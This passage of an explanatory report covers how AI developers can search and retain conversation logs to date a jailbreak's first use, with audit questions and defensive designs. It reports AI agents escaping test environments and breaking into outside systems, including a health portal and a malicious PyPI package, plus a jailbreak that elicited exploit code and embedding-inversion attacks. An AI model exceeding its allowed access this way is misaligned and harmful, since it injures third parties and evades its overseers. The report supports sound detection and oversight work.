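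Prince was right to be careful, because Graham-Cumming and Martinho's *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure* soon listed two earlier attempts, at 03:58:34 and 04:20:30 on the same morning. Cloudflare recorded no further attempts for more than eight days after those three. The next came nine minutes after the flaw became public, and by 12 December Cloudflare was blocking an average of 27,439 requests a minute.

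The three early requests came within 40 minutes of one another and gave identical descriptions of the sender's browser, so one person or tool probably sent them all. Cloudflare describes them as limited testing and doesn't say whether the sender was an attacker or a researcher. The timing fits a sender who had just learned of the flaw. The Chinese company Alibaba had reported it to Log4j's developers on 24 November. On 30 November, the day before the requests, a proposed fix appeared in the project's public code, and a reader could have worked out the attack from it.

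Cloudflare could see the requests but not what happened on the servers behind it. Under Fernway's rule, the requests would count as failed or unresolved attempts, not a first use.

The search might also have missed disguised attempts. All three requests it found contained the telltale text in plain form. Within days of disclosure, attackers were using Log4j's own commands to assemble that text letter by letter, which a simple search for the plain version misses. Graham-Cumming and Martinho don't say which patterns Cloudflare searched for in its older records. Disguised attempts probably matter little for the Log4Shell search, because nobody was blocking the plain text before 9 December and attackers had no reason to hide it. Someone using a jailbreak faces safeguards from the start, so even the earliest prompts may be disguised.

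### Server logs and MOVEit

MOVEit Transfer is software that companies use to send files securely. Over the weekend of 27–28 May 2023, a criminal group called Clop used a flaw in it to steal data from many companies at once. Progress Software, which makes MOVEit, warned customers on 31 May.

The estimated start of the activity then moved back twice. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm GreyNoise had seen possibly related scanning in early March. On 8 June the consulting firm Kroll, which was helping victims, published much earlier dates in Kroll's *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023). Its staff had read the web server logs of affected clients and found these episodes:

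| Date | Activity in the logs |
|---|---|
| 6–18 July 2021 | Requests for the code that identifies each customer, probably sent by hand |
| 27 April 2022 | Automated requests for about two hours, reaching two clients within 24 seconds |
| 15–16 May 2023 | The same activity on a larger scale, for 20 hours |
| 22 May 2023 | Requests for customer codes, for less than 22 minutes |
| 27–28 May 2023 | The mass theft |

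Kroll connected the old activity with the theft because the requests were alike and the network addresses pointed to Clop. It calls the requests from April 2022 and May 2023 identical. Earlier investigations had attributed the July 2021 address to Clop, which was attacking a different company's software that month. The address evidence is weaker for April 2022, because that address was only in the same range as four that Clop used in an attack in February 2023. Still, Kroll says with high confidence that somebody was using or testing the method in both July 2021 and April 2022.

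The July 2021 activity came nearly 23 months before the public warning, and it was found only because the clients had kept their logs that long. A company with 90 days of logs, or even a full year, would have put the start at 15 May 2023, because the April 2022 activity was 13 months old by then.

Kroll searched only its own clients' records and doesn't say how many of those clients had logs from 2021. Clop may have tested the method earlier on companies that it never robbed, and those companies would have had no reason to hire Kroll. Still, the logs contain the attackers' early trials, from when they were working by hand, and a developer investigating a jailbreak would very much want to find similar trials. A search for only the final attack of May 2023 would have missed them.

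### Break-ins by AI agents

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI searched their own records and found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems while trying to complete tests or research tasks for their developers. These were not jailbreaks, because no user had tricked the models into doing it.

Both searches followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

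| Where the agent broke in | When | Developer found it | Developer notified the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations, during Anthropic's security tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 or 12 August | 10 September |
| New South Wales government website (OpenAI) | June | 29 September | By 2 October |

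According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its staff began reviewing stored test transcripts on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six test runs, four of them against the same organisation.

Anthropic found the evidence after two days of searching. It had been in storage for about three months. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the tests. Anthropic admits that the two companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

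The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed a break-in either. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 real computers ran it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but apparently nobody traced it to Anthropic.

Anthropic's search was easier than a search for a jailbreak would be. One run in 23,500 contained a break-in, about 240 times the rate of true uses in Fernway's traffic. Contact with the real internet is also a fairly concrete thing to look for, and the records came from the company's own tests, so no customer's contract or deletion schedule restricted the search.

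Even so, the July review didn't find the January incident. According to the July post, the review covered runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The post doesn't explain how staff selected or searched those runs, so it's unclear whether the review didn't include the January run or the search missed it.

The Medicare case took longer. An OpenAI agent that lacked the public models' safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it found a way into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and messages, released by the Australian government in November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent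 evaluation and training runs". Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* gives 11 August as the day OpenAI identified it.

The break-in was discovered 54 or 55 days after it happened, and OpenAI didn't tell anyone in Australia for another month. The government hadn't detected the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why, and that OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

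According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said the second delay happened because it wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A developer with an unconfirmed early match for a jailbreak will be tempted to wait for the same reason.

OpenAI then widened the search to 50 petabytes of records, more than 5,000 times the text that Fernway has to scan. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI is looking for unauthorised access to websites, changes to them, actions involving passwords and the use of sensitive credentials, and is using AI for much of the searching. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations. There were probably fewer break-ins than that, because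 OpenAI also notifies organisations when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public.

OpenAI found the New South Wales case, in which its agents had accessed historical data on bushfires, through the wider review. The break-in happened in the same month as the Medicare one, but OpenAI found it about seven weeks later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). The August review had either missed that run or not reached it. At more than $500,000 a day, three months of searching would cost over $45 million.

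OpenAI says it is "working back through the records month by month". This order reaches the oldest incident last, so any date OpenAI gives for the first incident is provisional until the search is finished.

### The Fable 5 bypass

The best-known jailbreak dispute of 2026 took place within a month. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

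The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Over the next two weeks, it studied the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, along with a new programme for outside researchers to submit possible jailbreaks.

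Anthropic's account, published on 30 June, covers how the bypass worked, which other models could do the same things, how often the new classifier blocks the method, and what government testers thought of the safeguards. It doesn't report any search for other people who used the method between 9 and 12 June, or give a date of first use. The closest it comes is a general remark that some of the model's defences involve "retroactively analyzing patterns of misuse".

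In one way, a search would have been unusually easy. The model had been public for only about three days, and Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applied throughout. On 30 June the oldest conversations still had at least nine days left before deletion, and almost no new ones were arriving because of the suspension. Some of the traffic was held on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but the records of the rest should have been complete from the first hour.

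Telling uses of the jailbreak from innocent requests would have been much harder. According to Anthropic, the bypass yielded only routine defensive security work, which many honest programmers also ask for. The new classifier produces more false matches, so running it over the June traffic would have flagged many innocent customers. Anthropic also considered the jailbreak minor. It may have decided a search wasn't worth the intrusion, or it may have run one without publishing the result.

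None of the accounts described here gives the date a jailbreak was first used, but a developer may have published one elsewhere. It could be in a model's system card, a threat report, a risk report or the write-up of a bounty programme, and anyone claiming that no such date has been published would have to check all of these. Some results may also reach only governments, since Anthropic has promised to give officials its threat intelligence reports before publication.

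## Preparing logs and tools before the next discovery

Decisions that Fernway made long before 1 September limited its search. It kept text for 30 days, and after that it kept nothing a new detector could read. Nobody had measured how well its tools find early drafts of a jailbreak. A developer can change all of this between discoveries, but most ways of searching further back cost money or require storing more of its users' private information.

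### Records that can outlive the text

Storage space is rarely the obstacle to keeping old conversations. Fernway's 40 million conversations a day take up about 0.32 terabytes, so a year of them would need 117 terabytes. At an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte, that would cost about $2,300 a month. Fernway deletes the text because it contains people's illnesses, divorces and business plans. It could keep something smaller instead, as long as a detector written next year could still use it.

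| Record | What a later detector can do with it | Can a reviewer confirm a match? | Cost to Fernway per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier scores | Almost nothing | No | Under a gigabyte |
| Hashes of each user message | Find copies and light edits | The prompt, if nearly identical, but not the answer | 0.1 terabytes |
| One embedding per conversation | Find rewordings and many translations | No | 0.12 terabytes and $1,600 |
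| A written summary of each conversation | Search the summary, if it covers the method | No | About $19,500 |
| Full text of a random 1% | Everything | Yes | 3 gigabytes, and 400,000 people's chats |
| Full text of everything | Everything | Yes | 0.32 terabytes, and everyone's chats |

Classifier scores are easy to store but nearly useless for finding earlier uses of a jailbreak, because a jailbreak usually works by getting a low score. Sometimes a developer doesn't have the scores at all. When Anthropic's weapons classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, the flag that disabled blocking also disabled logging. According to The Next Web, nobody could later find the affected traffic without the raw transcripts. Anthropic still had those, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's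 own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Hashes are probably the best value. Engineers can compute the MinHash signatures of a newly reported exploit and thousands of generated variants, then compare them with a year of stored signatures. Bilge and Dumitras could similarly date old attacks because Symantec had kept file hashes for years. A near-perfect match shows that the user sent almost the same text, but not how the model answered, so Fernway should also store whether the model refused. Anyone who holds a signature can check whether a guessed message matches it. Mixing a secret key into the hash function limits this check to people who have the key.

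Embeddings would find the reworded prompt from 9 August, which hashes miss. Fernway has to keep the embedding model as well, since vectors from different models aren't comparable. False matches are a harder problem. At a rate of one in 10,000, a year of vectors would produce about 1.5 million, and neither a judge nor a reviewer could sort them without the text. But an old vector can still be good evidence about a known account. If someone has a confirmed use in August and a nearly identical vector in May, that person probably sent the same prompt then.

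Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is one design for keeping summaries. A model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wants done, while leaving out private details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. On 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio sorted 94% correctly.

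Dropping small groups protects individuals, but it also removes the first user of a jailbreak. Anthropic runs a separate version of Clio for safety work, and its results can be linked back to accounts, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*. Only a small number of authorised staff can see those results.

Fernway could keep the answer for each conversation and discard the groups. The question should then be about the form of the conversation instead of its topic, for example "How does the user try to change the way the assistant behaves, if at all?" An answer like "asks for a character who opens every reply with the same phrase" would let Fernway find the role-play jailbreak months later and reveal little about the user. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that a poorly phrased question can put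 conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adds that a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will always find one, so Fernway's question needs a "nothing notable" option.

Summaries are expensive too. The table uses Clio's 2024 cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, about twelve times Fernway's cost for embeddings. Summaries also aren't automatically private. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted chats in a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of invented target chats, though Anthropic considers such planting impractical on its live system.

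A small random sample of full text can be searched with any future detector, and reviewers can read the matches, but it will probably miss a jailbreak that has been used only a few times. With a 1% sample, the chance of catching at least one of N uses is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 87% for 200 uses but only 10% for ten. On average, 99 uses go by before the sample catches one. So the sample can show that a jailbreak was already common in May, but it will almost never contain the first use. Fernway should sample conversations instead of accounts. If one attacker uses the jailbreak in 50 conversations, a 1% sample of conversations has a 39% chance of including at least one of them, but a 1% sample of accounts has only a 1% chance of including the attacker.

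### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding can hold enough information to recover a text's exact wording. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) describes a method that trains one model to guess a text from its vector and another to correct the guess repeatedly, by embedding each guess and comparing it with the target vector. In the best case, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It also recovered full names from clinical notes. The paper concluded that embeddings need "the same precautions as raw data".

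The attack has since become easier to carry out. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) recovered the key meaning of texts without training a separate attack for each embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need leaked pairs of texts and vectors. But every attack it lists requires either such pairs or access to the embedding model, so Fernway can make theft less damaging by using an embedding model that outsiders can't query and storing it separately from the vectors.

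Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal*, adapted the 2023 method to two current commercial embedding models. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the adapted attack recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. Training it took about two and a half days on five graphics cards. The health figure may be high because people phrase such questions alike ("What are the symptoms of..."). Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, and they tested only one attack, so a better one might recover more.

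All of those texts were 60 to 80 characters long, about one sentence. A single vector for a 2,000-token conversation probably reveals far less of its wording. But Fernway finds an exploit more reliably when it embeds a long message in short pieces, and short pieces are likely to be the easiest to turn back into text.

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026), inversion failed to recover meaningful wording from embeddings pooled over every four tokens and blurred with random noise. This possible defence would not suit a long-term archive because it needs 500 vectors for each Fernway conversation, or about 61 terabytes a day at Fernway's vector size. Fernway could add noise to ordinary embeddings instead, but that would also make the similarity scores that the detector relies on less accurate, so Fernway would have to test how much noise the detector can tolerate.

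Until someone demonstrates a defence that leaves the search working, Fernway should treat a stored embedding as if it were the conversation. It should delete the embedding when the user asks, limit who can open it, and not keep it for zero data retention (ZDR) customers unless they agree.

### Choosing a retention period

The right period depends on how long a developer usually takes to notice a jailbreak. A search can reach the first use only if

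D ≤ R − f

where D is the number of days from first use to discovery, R is the retention period and f is the number of days lost before the freeze. If half of all discoveries come more than 30 days after first use, a 30-day period misses the start in at least half of the cases.

To compare longer retention periods, Fernway needs a rough estimate of how the delays between first use and discovery are distributed. Suppose the median delay is 30 days, the chance of discovery is the same every day, and staff always take two days to freeze deletion. With a retention period of R days, the share of first uses still stored after the freeze is 1 − 2^(−(R − 2)/30).

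| Retention period | First uses within reach | Conversations held at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 48% | 1.2 billion |
| 60 days | 74% | 2.4 billion |
| 90 days | 87% | 3.6 billion |
| 180 days | 98% | 7.2 billion |

Ninety days looks like a reasonable choice for a model that could help with weapons. Compared with 30 days, it triples the amount of stored text and nearly doubles the share of first uses that a search can find. Extending the period to 180 days adds only 11 percentage points. For a model that can't do much harm, even 30 days may be too long. A table like this, based on the developer's own delays, also gives the lawyers a better reason for storing the text than "security".

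A developer can't measure a delay longer than its own records. Suppose Fernway has investigated ten jailbreaks, with 28 searchable days for each. In four cases, use clearly began 3, 8, 15 and 24 days before discovery. In the other six, the matches went back to the first day of the records, so those delays were at least 28 days. The median of all ten is therefore at least 28 days. Leaving out the six would give a median of 11.5 days and make 30 days of storage seem ample, so Fernway should record them as "28 days or more". If the searchable period differed between searches, Fernway could combine the exact and minimum delays with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early.

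I know of no published data on how long jailbreaks go undiscovered. Developers took between about eight weeks and seven months to find the break-ins by AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web describes another case, in which contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and the access stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off the company. None of these was a jailbreak, and cases that staff catch within a day rarely make the news. Still, a 30-day retention period would have missed the start of all the AI agents' break-ins.

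The US government has had a similar argument about its own computer logs. *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), also known as memorandum M-21-31, required agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper and slower. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded that rule on 22 May 2026 because keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

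Agencies must now keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. "Searchable" means that a detection can run on the data immediately, and "retrievable" means that staff may first have to move or unpack it. The memorandum isn't quite consistent, since the maturity level that agencies must reach within 320 days of the accompanying guidance requires only three months of searchable logs.

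Neither rule binds AI developers, and most of these logs record events such as logins and network connections. The closest equivalent to a stored conversation is a full recording of network traffic. The 2021 rule required agencies to keep those recordings for only 72 hours, even though the government wanted 30 months of logs. Fernway would also do well to keep content for less time than other records, such as 90 days for conversation text and a year for hashes and refusals.

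### Planting known examples

Fernway's estimate of its recall affects every date it reports, and it can measure recall before it needs it:

1. An engineer copies a day of stored traffic to a separate system with the same access limits. Planting examples in the real logs would create false matches for the next search.
2. People who didn't build the detector write examples of an older, known jailbreak. They include light edits, rewordings, translations and clumsy first drafts, with a range of harmful requests.
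3. They send these to the model version of that period and insert the conversations into the copy, with ordinary-looking accounts, times and classifier scores.
4. The whole search runs on the copy, including the judge and the human reviewers, who don't know how many examples are there.
5. The engineer counts how many examples of each kind survived every step, then deletes the copy.

The results might look like this, with the range showing the uncertainty that comes from planting only 60 of each kind.

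| Kind of example | Planted | Found | Recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light edits | 60 | 60 | 100% | 94–100% |
| Rewordings | 60 | 54 | 90% | 80–95% |
| Translations | 60 | 45 | 75% | 63–84% |
| Early drafts | 60 | 18 | 30% | 20–43% |

The overall recall of 74% means little because it depends on how many of each kind the engineer chose to plant. Fernway could have reported 100% by planting only light edits. The last row matters most for dating the jailbreak's first use.

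A planted example can also test the logging itself. Fernway could send one harmless, labelled message a day through every route to its models, including the phone app, each cloud platform and the contractors' tools, then check that each one appears in the searchable records with the right time and a classifier score. This test could have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms within a day or so instead of eleven months. The 2021 memorandum required alerts when logging stopped unexpectedly, but such an alert might not have helped Anthropic, because a setting had switched the logging off.

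### Rerunning detectors on a schedule

Most developers will improve a detector for weeks after a jailbreak comes to light, as reviewers confirm new variants. Fernway could rerun each updated detector over the stored traffic, since a single early search would use the worst version. The reruns might also uncover methods that nobody has reported.

Running a full embedding pass over all 30 days of text every week would cost about $2.5 million a year. Fernway can do most of the same work for less:

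- It keeps the vectors from the day each conversation arrives, instead of only for the length of a search, so it can cheaply check every newly confirmed exploit against the whole month.
- Each night it runs the latest version of every trained classifier on the one day of text that is about to expire, and holds back whatever the classifiers mark. At the price of embedding, this costs $1,600 a day, or about $584,000 a year.

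The nightly run checks every conversation one last time, with the best available detector, before deletion. But a use that only the classifier can recognise may go undetected for nearly a month, so for a severe jailbreak Fernway should pay for a full pass straight away.

Rerunning detectors multiplies false matches. If Fernway has 100 detectors and each wrongly flags one in 100 million conversations, reviewers will get 40 false matches a day, which one person can check in about an hour and a half. If each wrongly flags one in a million, reviewers will get 4,000 a day. Detectors that can't reach the lower rate should run only after a new report.

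Each run should leave a record of the detector version, the threshold, the dates and products covered, and the number of marks. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports similar advice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which treats an AI tool's output as derived data. CISA wants agencies to keep the link to the original record, with enough detail to reproduce or challenge the result. Once the original has expired, the run record is the only evidence of the search.

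### Questions for a developer that found no earlier use

A developer that reports no earlier use may have searched thoroughly or hardly at all. An outside auditor can usually tell how thorough the search was from dates, counts and tests, without reading any conversations.

1. When did the report of the jailbreak arrive, and when did deletion stop? The auditor should ask for the original email and the storage system's change log.
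2. What is the date of the oldest conversation that the detector read, for each product? The answer should come from a query, since the retention policy shows only what ought to be there. If the model came out two months before that date, the search covered only part of its life.
3. Which routes to the model did the search leave out? Developers will probably mention ZDR and customer-held storage, but they may forget contractors and internal tools. Anthropic has written that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".
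4. When did the team write the rule for first use, and did anyone change it after the first query?
5. How many planted examples of each kind did the search find, and who wrote them? If the developer planted none, its recall is unknown, and so is the meaning of an empty result.
6. How many conversations did the detector mark, and why did reviewers reject each one? A detector that marks nothing in a billion conversations is probably too strict or broken. The auditor can pick 20 rejected matches and ask staff who weren't involved to judge them again.
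7. Which genuine matches did reviewers set aside? "No earlier use" sometimes turns out to mean no earlier use by a customer, or none that the developer considered serious.
8. How many uses could the search have missed? Fernway's answer would be up to ten if recall on early versions was only 30%.
9. Can the developer run the same search again while the auditor watches? If the text has expired, the auditor should ask for the run records and try the saved detector on fresh planted examples.
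10. Has the developer ever corrected an earlier answer? In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", having published the original while the contractor gap was still open. An auditor should count a correction like that in a developer's favour, because it shows that somebody kept looking. Anthropic also wrote that finding the gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about, and the auditor should ask what it has done to look for them.
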